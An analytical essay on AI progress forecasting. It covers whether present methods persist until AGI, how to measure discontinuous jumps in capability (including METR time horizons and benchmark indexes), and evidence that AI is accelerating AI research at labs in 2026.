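The length of the medium term depends mostly on when it ends. Agents and reasoning models, which are possible markers of its start, appeared about a year apart, while the possible end dates range over decades. Even within the panel's forecast, the conditional 25% and 75% dates are 2039 and 2065, so a medium term that began in 2024 would last 15 years by the first date and 41 by the second.

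If the medium term began with agents and ended with Astra, it lasted a little over three years. Counted from the reference date of May 2020, it lasted a little over six, because that count includes the years when developers were still working on systems they already had a clear path to building.

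## Checking whether techniques carry over

A medium term that lasts for decades gives developers much more time to replace their methods than one of three years. But length is only a rough guide to whether techniques carry over, so one also has to look at the methods themselves. In *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, Baum suggests that the medium-term AI hypothesis is likely to hold if near-term techniques and social issues "persist to a significant extent" until someone builds long-term AI. For techniques, this means that methods in use at the reference date must still contribute substantially to the AI that exists when the medium term ends.

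The best test of whether an old method carries over is to remove it from the new system, or replace it with whatever came before it, and measure how much worse the system gets. A few old routines that nobody deleted would not be enough to show that techniques carry over.

The medium term that followed May 2020 has probably not ended, because GPT-6 Astra probably falls short of human-level general intelligence. We can therefore observe how much carried over from May 2020 to December 2026, but we can still only forecast whether today's methods will last until AGI.

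### Comparing the components

The comparison has four steps:

1. List the main components of AI at the reference date.
2. Find out what does each component's job in the later system.
3. Mark each component as kept, modified or replaced.
4. Decide how much each component counts, and publish these weights with the result.

A component counts as kept if the same idea does the same job, even on a much larger scale. It counts as modified if developers have changed its form or found a new use for it, and as replaced if a different idea now does its job.

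The table applies this to language models. Its 2020 column covers the whole field, because GPT-3 itself used neither reinforcement learning nor search. Companies keep many details of their best models secret, so the entries for architecture and data rely partly on open models.

| Component | May 2020 | Recent models | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Transformer | Transformer, often with only some parts active at a time | Modified |
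| Main training objective | Predicting the next piece of text | The same | Kept |
| Data | Filtered web text | More text, better filters, and text from other models | Modified |
| Reinforcement learning | Mostly games, with a few experiments on language | A major stage of training | Modified |
| Search at run time | Trying out moves in games such as Go | Long written reasoning and repeated attempts | Modified |
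| Hardware | Chips that do many calculations at once | Faster chips of the same general kind | Kept |

To turn the marks into a score, give each component 1 if it is kept, ½ if it is modified and 0 if it is replaced, then take a weighted average:

continuity = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here s is a component's score and w is its weight. With equal weights, language models get 4 out of 6, or 67%. A stricter assessor might decide that written reasoning has little in common with searching through Go moves, and mark both search and reinforcement learning as replaced. The overall score is then 50%. If the assessor also gives those two components triple weight, it falls to 30%. The facts about the models are the same in all three cases, so the overall score is hard to interpret without the component scores and weights.

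The weights should reflect how much a system would lose without each component. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates this for the transformer by comparing it with the LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one step at a time. At the amount of computation typical of notable models in 2023, a developer who went back to the LSTM would need about 352 times as much computation to get the same performance. The transformer was already in use in May 2020, so this is good evidence that an old component still contributes substantially to performance.

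Reinforcement learning also deserves a high weight. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that moving to reasoning models gave the same benefit as a tenfold increase in initial training computation, though these models also cost much more to run.

### Google DeepMind's case for continuation

Whether these components will last until AGI is harder to judge. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind assume that the current paradigm, which they define broadly, will remain the dominant way to improve AI for the foreseeable future. They name two findings that would prove them wrong. Progress could slow to a crawl before AI becomes capable of severe harm, or a rival paradigm could take over. They make three claims against each possibility:

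| Possibility | Claim | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | More computation, more data and better algorithms drove past progress | Computation in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024 |
| Progress stalls | All three can keep growing at recent rates until about 2030 | A study of power, chips, data and processing delays found no insurmountable limit |
| Progress stalls | This growth will keep making AI more capable | It has done so for years |
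| A rival takes over | The current paradigm has a first-mover advantage | Companies have already bought the equipment and trained the staff |
| A rival takes over | Continued progress reduces the incentive to fund alternatives | Alternatives are riskier and take longer to pay off |
| A rival takes over | No mature alternative shows similar promise | They know of none |

The claim about growth until 2030 is the most ambitious. Fourfold annual growth in training computation is faster than the peak growth in mobile phone adoption, which doubled each year. If this growth continued, a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's. The study found this technically feasible, but companies would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. Shah and colleagues expect them to spend that much only if the models developed along the way are good enough to justify it.

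Progress has not stalled so far. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), three of whom also worked on the earlier Google DeepMind paper, list recent achievements in *From AGI to ASI*. These include finding nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system and translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. The group still thinks the current paradigm could reach its natural limits by the end of the decade.

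If progress stalled, developers might go on using the same methods for years, and AGI would come later. If a rival paradigm took over, it would replace those methods. However, the current paradigm, as Shah and colleagues define it, could survive even if most of the components in the table were replaced. Their case therefore supports the claim that AI will keep learning from large amounts of data and computation more strongly than the claim that any particular technique will last.

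### Whether investment protects current methods

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the argument from investment is weaker if each generation of models costs much more than the last, because companies then have more reason to pay for a cheaper alternative. The cost of training leading models grew by a factor of 2.4 a year between 2016 and 2024. Five more years at that rate would multiply it by about 80. Shah and colleagues still expect the current paradigm to attract the vast majority of research money, because abandoning it could make existing data centres and skills much less valuable.

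Some investors are already funding people who want new ideas. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, has raised $3 billion for his company Safe Superintelligence. He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and he expects another age of research from 2026, give or take a few years. His funding is enough to test a new idea seriously, but Fortune (2025) put spending on AI hardware and energy in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

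High costs can also lead developers to make cheaper versions of the same methods. Kembery describes Microsoft's small Phi models, one of which matched or beat models with about twice as many parameters. Microsoft trained them partly on textbook-style material generated by GPT-3.5. The savings came from better data, and the developers needed a larger model of the same kind to produce it. In the component table, this would count as a modification.

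First-mover advantage from past investment is probably a fairly good reason to expect current AI hardware to last, but a weaker reason to expect the transformer to last. A method that needed completely different chips would have to compete with an enormous stock of existing equipment, whereas a new architecture that ran on the same chips could use that equipment immediately. The transformer replaced the LSTM in this way, despite years of expertise with LSTMs.

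### What AI researchers think

Many researchers doubt that current methods will be enough to reach AGI. AAAI (2025), the main American AI association, surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research. It asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, and 76% of those who answered said "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Fortune linked this result to Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had said that scaling up language models would not be enough for human-level AI.

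The survey had 475 respondents. About two-thirds gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% gave corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and many skipped some. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body. The 76% is therefore probably a share of fewer than 475 people, and those who chose the questions on AGI may not be typical of the rest.

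Even a perfect sample would not settle whether techniques will carry over. A researcher who thinks that AGI needs today's methods plus a working long-term memory would call scaling alone "unlikely" to succeed, but would expect nearly every component in the table to carry over.

The questions on reasoning are more relevant to continuity. Of those who answered, 61.8% thought that at least half the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they apply explicit rules to explicit statements. If so, developers would have to do much more than adjust their current methods. But it is unclear how to measure what share of the techniques is symbolic, and later results make the estimate look too high. Genewein and colleagues mention AI-generated mathematics that includes many proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Language models do much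 of the reasoning there, although the checker is symbolic.

AAAI published the survey in March 2025, about a year and a half before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so some respondents may have changed their minds. The expert panel's spring 2026 forecast of AGI in 2050 does not update the survey's findings, because the panel's definition of AGI allowed any method.

Some of the criticism has held up. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists shortcomings from the AAAI report, including trouble with long-term planning, no continual learning, and no structured memory of past events. Astra still lost what it had learned when a session ended.

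The critics disagree about the remedy, and their proposals would change different components:

- **Giving AI a body.** In the AAAI report's chapter on embodied AI, researchers argue that a system can't learn how to act just by reading text or watching video. Their approach would change the data and the training, although some of them also use language models to plan what robots do.
- **Learning on the job.** Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, points out that companies train models in advance to use web browsers and spreadsheets. He thinks this approach is doomed if developers are close to an AI that learns as people do. Such an AI could replace much of today's training.
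- **Combining agents.** *Position* (2026) makes the case for systems of agents, on the grounds that scaling up a single model brings diminishing returns. This would mostly change the software around the models, which Shah and colleagues already count as part of the current paradigm.

More information may not lead these people to agree. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive.

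### Many small improvements or a few large ones

Past progress gives another clue about how long methods last. If AI improved mostly through small changes, its components probably changed gradually. If most of the improvement came from a few large changes, another one could replace many components at once.

Researchers measure an improvement by how much computation it saves. A method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computation has a gain of 10. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms produced a total gain of about 22,000 in language models between 2012 and 2023.

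Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where this gain came from. They trained small transformers, changed one feature at a time, and found that most changes produced a gain of less than a factor of 2. The changes also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gave an expected total of 21.7, but making all the changes together produced a gain of only 7.9.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation. It had a gain of 7.9 at one level of performance and 29 at a higher level. Extrapolating to the amount of computation typical of notable models in 2023 gave the following breakdown:

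| Change | Gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352 | 72% |
| A better balance between model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| **Total** | **About 3,360** | **100%** |

Because the gains multiply, each one's share is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total gain. The transformer's share, for example, is ln 352 / ln 3,360, or about 72%. The better balance between model size and data came from a 2022 finding that developers should increase both equally. An influential 2020 study had advised them to put more of any extra computation into model size.

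Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress has been uneven, with long periods of small refinements between rare changes of architecture. But the transformer dates from 2017, before the May 2020 reference date, and the better balance between model size and training data changed their proportions, not the underlying techniques. The results are therefore compatible with high continuity since 2020. They give less reason to expect continuity in the future, because the next large gain may also need a new architecture.

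The apparent speed of progress depends heavily on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of transformers in which only some parts are active at a time, each trained with more computation than the last. The gain over an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, while the gain over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of 2. An assessment that starts in 2012 therefore shows rapid improvement in algorithms, but one that starts in May 2020, when developers already had transformers, shows a single doubling from this change.

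The main weakness is the extrapolation from small models. The largest transformer in these experiments had about 29 million parameters, roughly one six-thousandth as many as GPT-3. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, commenting on an earlier version, describes the researchers as "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude. The two largest changes still account for most of the gain even if the measured difference in how the two designs scale is off by 25%. However, the work covers nothing after 2023 and leaves out the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models.

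It also did not test the effect of training data, which may have mattered more than algorithms. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained small models with different combinations of published model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. The newer data produced a gain of 12, and the newer designs produced a gain of 3.7. The 2019 collection contained only pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, while later collections drew on far more of the web and used trained programs to pick out useful text.

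Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on model design was unimportant. Much of it made very large training runs possible, a benefit that experiments on small models can't detect. Large models may also benefit less from careful selection of data. Many of the gains of the last two years came from reinforcement learning, which Patel and Han did not study.

Unlike Gundlach and colleagues, Genewein and colleagues attribute the gains in efficiency largely to many small changes. They cite earlier work and did not run new experiments. The disagreement matters less for the period since May 2020, because neither account includes a change in that period as large as the switch to the transformer. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, an open model released almost six years later, and finds that their algorithms do not look very different.

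Companies' choices may also explain part of the pattern. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past algorithms worked best at large scale, but suggests that researchers developed them because their companies were buying more and more computation. If computation became scarce, researchers might look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as some academics already do, so a shortage could change which techniques they develop as well as slow progress.

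### Waiting for one missing breakthrough

Baum expected a long medium term to have less continuity, but described a possible exception in which AI needs only one more breakthrough to reach AGI and researchers take many decades to find it. Techniques and social issues could stay much the same until then.

Baum's exception would be unusual because it requires developers to replace almost none of the original components for decades. If they replace a fraction r of the original components still in use each year, the share that survives after t years is (1 − r)ᵗ. If r is 3%, a figure invented for illustration, 83% survive after 6 years, 45% after 26 and 9% after 80.

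That could happen if current methods stayed profitable, since people would still pay for translation and programming help from a system that never became an AGI. But a long wait would weaken one of Shah and colleagues' reasons for expecting the paradigm to last, because researchers have less incentive to ignore alternatives once progress stops. After early hopes of human-level AI failed, most researchers moved on to other work.

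Continuity should be judged by whether the breakthrough adds to the existing components or replaces them, not by the wait for it. Nobody can be sure in advance which it will do, so it makes sense to calculate a score for each possibility.

Long-term memory is a good example, since it may be the largest gap in current models. If developers add it to today's systems, the list grows to seven components, and memory scores zero because it had no counterpart at the reference date. With equal weights, continuity falls from 67% to 57%. If memory instead requires a completely different kind of learner, that learner might replace the architecture, training objective, data and reinforcement learning. Continuity would then fall to 25%, since only the hardware and a modified form of search would remain.

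The memory breakthrough could well be an addition if Khoja and Hiscott are right to compare it to the first reasoning models, which developers built on top of existing language models. Even with high continuity, presentists might not care about AGI. Baum thought they would be unlikely to take an interest if it were 500 years away, however familiar its components looked.

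## Measuring whether capabilities grow smoothly or jump

Capabilities can jump unexpectedly even when a new system uses familiar techniques. GPT-3, for example, was mostly a larger GPT-2, but it was much better at picking up new tasks. Checking for such jumps requires a way to distinguish them from progress that is merely fast.

### Counting a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers last updated substantially in April 2020, measures a jump by how many years early a result arrived. One takes the last result, estimates how fast the technology had been improving, and works out how many years of that progress the new result represents. Then one subtracts the time that really passed. If the technology had been gaining a fixed amount each year, the formula is:

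years ahead of trend = (new result − last result) / yearly gain − years since the last result

In AI Impacts' example, a technology had been improving by two units a year, and its last result, five years ago, was 600 units. A new result of 800 units represents 100 years of progress at that rate in only five years, so it is 95 years ahead of the trend.

Many measures of AI multiply by a fixed factor each year instead, which requires logarithms:

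years ahead of trend = log(new result / last result) / log(yearly growth factor) − years since the last result

Suppose scores on a measure double every year, and a new system scores eight times as high as the last one, which came out six months earlier. An eightfold increase is three doublings, or three years of progress. Only half a year has passed, so the new system is 2.5 years ahead of the trend.

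The choice between the two formulas can matter more than the data. Suppose the only earlier scores were 50 and, a year later, 100. These fit both a trend that doubles every year and one that gains 50 points a year. If the next system scores 800 six months later, it is 2.5 years ahead of the doubling trend but 13.5 years ahead of the other.

AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years "moderate" and one of at least 100 years "large". Its researchers also judged subjectively whether each jump was "robust", meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new result to fall well outside any plausible continuation of it.

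### Jumps in the history of technology

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines 38 trends in 21 areas, from ship size to chess programs. It reports 88 jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Of these, 39 were large, but many of the earlier trends were too unclear for the jumps to mean much. Only ten events, all described in the paper, caused a jump that was both large and robust.

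| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern, a giant steamship | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
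| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of a bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

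About a third of the 38 trends had a large, robust jump, but the researchers mostly chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the share among technologies in general is probably lower. Even in these trends, only 1.4% of new results on average were large, robust jumps. The researchers may have missed some jumps because they followed some trends for only a short time.

Several of the jumps came from gradual progress that suddenly became relevant. Early aeroplanes were about as fast as ocean liners but could not fly far enough to cross the Atlantic. Their speed and range both increased, and by the time one could make the crossing, in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best liner. Grace points out that someone watching the separate trends in speed and range could have predicted a similar jump from the ballistic missile.

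Whether progress looks like a jump can also depend on what one measures and which past trend one assumes. The first transatlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words. That was a huge improvement for a short message, but a ship would have delivered a message of more than about 1,400 words faster. The Great Eastern was 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size if one assumes that sizes had been growing linearly or exponentially. But warships had been growing along an even steeper curve, and by that standard the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years ahead.

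AI Impacts found far fewer jumps in measures that are close to a technology's purpose. Large jumps appeared in 11 of 16 trends in a single product feature, such as the size of a ship, but in none of the six trends in overall performance, such as the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day. Six trends is a small sample, but the difference makes sense because anyone with enough money can build one enormous ship, whereas overall performance depends on many things improving together.

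### Ten years in a fast field

Two of the trends were about AI. The ratings of the best chess programs contained no jump of more than ten years' progress between 1984 and 2018. There was also no such jump in the error rates in an image-recognition contest in 2012, when it was entered by AlexNet, a neural network that helped start the deep learning boom.

These results are weaker evidence of smooth progress than they look, because in a fast field a result must be far above the trend to count as a ten-year jump. If a measure doubles every year, a result that is ten years early must be about a thousand (2¹⁰) times as high as the trend predicted. If it doubles every four months, the result must be about a billion (2³⁰) times as high.

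The hypothetical system with eight times the last score would not count as a moderate jump, even though it arrived 2.5 years early, which is as long as the time between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. A more useful threshold for AI would depend on how long people need to prepare. If a government takes two years to write and enforce a safety rule, a two-year jump could use up all the time it expected to have for doing so.

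### Continuity in time and continuity in inputs

AI Impacts compares progress with the calendar. One can also compare it with the inputs that produce it, mainly computation, data and research effort.

In a hypothetical example, an AI's capability rises by one point each time its developers double their research effort, which they have been doing every year. Then they put AI agents to work as researchers, and total effort grows 16-fold in a single year. That is four doublings, so capability rises by four points instead of one. Capability is now three years ahead of its trend over time, but still on trend relative to research effort.

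Shah and colleagues assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities will increase fairly smoothly and predictably with computation, data and research effort. They make no assumption about how fast capabilities will grow over calendar time, because they think AI that automates AI research could cause a dramatic acceleration. Such an acceleration would break continuity in time but not in inputs, because automated research is itself an input.

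They do not need progress to be perfectly predictable, but they set three limits on surprises:

- **Not too large.** A model should not go from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in a single step.
- **Not too frequent.** Surprises should be rare enough that developers can afford to deal with each one.
- **Not too general.** A sudden improvement should affect a narrow ability. Other weaknesses will then probably still limit what the model can do in practice.

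If these limits hold, a developer can test its safety methods on each model and fix them before the next. It can prepare for the abilities it expects soon, such as hacking, rather than for every imaginable ability at once.

Shah and colleagues expect continuity partly because thousands of researchers are working on different parts of the problem. If the parts all have to work together, a breakthrough in one still leaves the whole limited by the others. If the parts can substitute for each other, total progress is a sum of many contributions, which tends to be steadier than any one of them. They also point to AI Impacts' finding that large jumps are rare, though they accept that a completely new paradigm could make this history a poor guide.

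Their other main evidence is that scores on broad sets of tests tend to rise predictably with computation. In a study by Owen, forecasts for models with ten times as much computation were off by up to 20 percentage points. That is accurate enough to rule out an unforeseen leap from 10% to 90%, but a model forecast to score 50% could still score 30% or 70%. Gadre and colleagues were more accurate, predicting the average error across 17 tasks to within one point from models that used a twentieth of the computation.

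Approximate continuity has two weaknesses. First, it is hard to test without a separate measure of research effort. If analysts infer how much research AI is doing from how fast models improve, any acceleration will seem to come with a matching increase in effort. Second, courts, schools and parliaments work by the calendar, so knowing that a sudden change was on trend relative to computation does little to help them.

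Some improvements also need hardly any extra input. GPT-6 Astra did much better on the ARC-AGI-3 games, without retraining, when software preserved its reasoning between moves. Shah and colleagues worry about such cases because someone outside the company could discover a better way to use a model that millions of people already have. Its users would then gain abilities that the company had never tested for safety.

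### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have reported many tasks on which larger models did no better than small ones until performance jumped at a certain size. In 2022, Wei and colleagues defined "emergent abilities" as those that are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, so that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. Shah and colleagues recount the debate about these abilities.

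Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that most of the apparent jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is exactly right. Suppose an answer has ten parts and a model has the same independent chance of getting each one right. Its chance of getting the whole answer right is then the chance for one part multiplied by itself ten times:

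| Chance of getting each part right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The first column shows gradual improvement, but someone who looks only at the second would think the model was useless for a long time and then suddenly became good. Schaeffer and colleagues found smoother trends when they used measures that give partial credit, such as the number of changes needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one.

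Smooth growth can also look like a jump when researchers test too few models, for example only five, each many times larger than the last. Ruan and colleagues later predicted accurately some of the abilities that Wei and colleagues had called emergent.

Shah and colleagues accept much of this criticism but add that people often care about the all-or-nothing score. A program with one wrong line may not run, and a bank transfer goes to the wrong person if one of the ten digits in the account number is wrong. Researchers may also choose the smooth measure only after they have seen the jump, which is too late for a warning.

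Schaeffer and colleagues are right about the cause of many jumps, but the jumps can still be harmful. A measure that gives partial credit is useful as an early warning if researchers choose it in advance and know how it relates to success at the whole task. An all-or-nothing measure is usually better for judging what a model can do now.

The largest jumps seem to be rare on either kind of measure. Shah and colleagues searched the research on emergence for cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% accuracy and found only a few. One was GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems, and another was GPT-4 on a puzzle that researchers had picked because language models did badly on it. Both involved an increase in training computation of roughly tenfold or more. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the computation in notable training runs has grown about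 4.5-fold a year, so a tenfold increase takes about a year and a half. Developers who test models of intermediate size have a better chance of anticipating such a jump.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) says it is still debated whether new abilities appear suddenly. It argues that institutions can plan for the overall trend, which has been steady for six years, even though a model can beat experts at one task and fail at a similar one.

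### Task time horizons

The best-known trend in AI capabilities comes from the evaluator METR, which times people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). The model did not necessarily work for that long, nor could it necessarily do everything a person does in an afternoon.

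*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives a doubling time of four months, or an eightfold increase each year. A model with twice the predicted horizon would therefore be only four months ahead of the trend.

Time horizons, like all-or-nothing scores, can rise sharply when a model makes fewer errors at each step. Suppose a task has many steps, and a model fails if it gets any of them wrong. With a 1% chance of an error at each step, the model has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. If the chance of an error falls to 0.1%, it has an even chance of finishing about 693 steps. This is only a rough model, because real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, but it shows how a steady reduction in errors can produce exponential growth in the length of tasks a model can finish.

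One explanation for the growth is that AI is on a stable exponential path. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) proposes another, that the curve combines progress in two technologies, the underlying language model and the reasoning that developers have since trained into it. New technologies often improve very quickly at first, so multiplying progress in the two can give a curve much like METR's, even if growth is about to slow. On this view, exponential growth will end unless another breakthrough follows reasoning.

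Both explanations fit METR's data up to early 2026, so the data could not settle this. Growth has continued since then, which slightly favours the first explanation. It does not rule out the second, which implies a slowdown but does not imply when it would start.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* also points out that people often share the graph to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the world's knowledge work, although the tasks behind it are in software engineering. This is a fair objection to the conclusion about jobs, but it matters less for detecting a jump, because even a narrow measure can show whether progress on that kind of task sped up.

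A more serious problem is that the tasks become too short to measure newer models. METR (2026) noted in February that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would grow from 4 hours and 50 minutes to eight hours in about three months. Longer tasks are expensive to add. To time two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours, researchers would have to pay for 3,200 hours of skilled work.

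*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updates METR's measurements with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

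Developers can train models on programming and mathematics by checking answers automatically, but automatic checking is much harder for a task such as choosing a research direction. Progress could therefore be very fast in one kind of work and slow in another, and a single trend line would hide the difference.

### Combining many benchmarks

A single benchmark is a poor way to measure a jump because it barely distinguishes between models when it is so hard that they all score close to zero or so easy that they all score close to 100%. For example, GPT-6 Astra's score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath is nearly perfect, so later models can barely improve on it, however much better they are.

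*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) addresses this by combining many benchmarks into one scale, so that progress can be measured on harder tests once easier ones stop being informative. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year on this scale, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The first formula works well here. A model that scored 1.1 units above the previous best after six months would represent two years of progress, so it would be 1.5 years ahead of the trend. A model ten years ahead would need to exceed the trend by about ten times the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

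Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines benchmarks in a similar way. When Epoch AI analysed whether progress has accelerated, it found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none on WeirdML V2, which tests models without external tools. However, WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models arrived, so the analysis could have missed a real acceleration.

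Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a more basic objection to all such comparisons. Nobody has a scale on which one more unit always means the same improvement in AI, as one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of heating. A gain of five points on a benchmark may be trivial in one part of the scale and transformative in another. If Lewis is right, even a straight line on an index doesn't prove that capabilities grew steadily.

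Converting scores into years does not solve this problem, because the calculation still assumes a particular shape for the earlier trend. The best available check is to repeat the calculation with different indexes and formulas. If the jump appears every time, it probably does not come from the choice of scale.

### When AI speeds up AI research

The most important possible break in the trend would come from AI that helps build better AI. METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 looking for such a break. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results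 from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4.

This is a small change by AI Impacts' measure. A year of progress at 1.9 times the old rate puts Anthropic 0.9 years ahead of the old trend, or 1.8 years ahead at the top of the confidence interval. At 1.9 times the old rate, getting ten years ahead would take about 11 years, and no single model would count as a ten-year jump because the lead would grow gradually.

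A change in the rate of growth can still matter more than a jump. If one model is a year ahead of trend and progress then returns to its old rate, the lead stays at one year. If progress instead speeds up to 1.9 times the old rate without a jump, the lead is 0.9 years after one year, 1.8 after two and 2.7 after three. The record temperature for superconductivity is a historical example of a change in rate. It rose by about 0.4 kelvin a year before the ceramic superconductor of 1987 and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards.

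It is hard for people outside Anthropic to distinguish a single jump in capabilities from a change in the rate of growth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the company's public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, with no other change in the rate, but he considers that explanation implausible once its unreleased models are included. He also notes that the result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt, for instance, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

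METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused most of it, perhaps 80%. If so, this is an early case of what Shah and colleagues described, in which progress speeds up in calendar time because AI has increased the amount of research. But the public cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

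Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages and considers what the assessment implies about each:

1. **Better models do more research work.** Davidson now thinks this effect is much stronger than he had believed.
2. **More research work adds to the total research effort.** This stage could fail if researchers have plenty of ideas but too few chips to test them. The speed-up so far rules out the most severe shortage, but a shortage could still come later.
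3. **More total effort produces better models.** Davidson thinks this stage is a little stronger than expected, because some of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning making improvements easier to find.

Continuity in inputs could fail at the third stage. If the same effort suddenly produces much more progress, capabilities are ahead of both their trend over time and their trend relative to inputs.

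Whether the loop keeps accelerating depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Shah and colleagues use a standard economic model, in which A is the efficiency of AI software and I is research effort:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here θ is a constant, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how much harder each further improvement becomes. If effort grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows r times as fast, where r = λ/β. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, effort rises in proportion to A. Growth then keeps accelerating if r is greater than 1, because each improvement helps produce a larger one, while the growth rate falls over time if r is less than 1.

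Erdil and colleagues estimated r at 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be above or below 1. Their typical estimates for four other kinds of software were above 1, but not by a statistically significant amount. The model is too optimistic in that it treats thought as the only input to research, when experiments also require computation, and too pessimistic in that it holds the number of chips fixed.

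OpenAI's reports also suggest an acceleration, though they mostly measure activity. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, but the company expected overall progress to grow more slowly than these figures. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI's agents could complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the tasks that involved writing code for running models. If every stage of research is necessary, the tasks that agents fail at will limit how much automating the others can speed it up.

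*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing a measure of AI progress, establishing its normal rate, and triggering safety measures when a new model breaks the trend. This would let outsiders apply the same rule to every company. The rule would work best with a range of values instead of a single cut-off. In August, for example, Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, using the private version, calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The estimates are too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter in practice.

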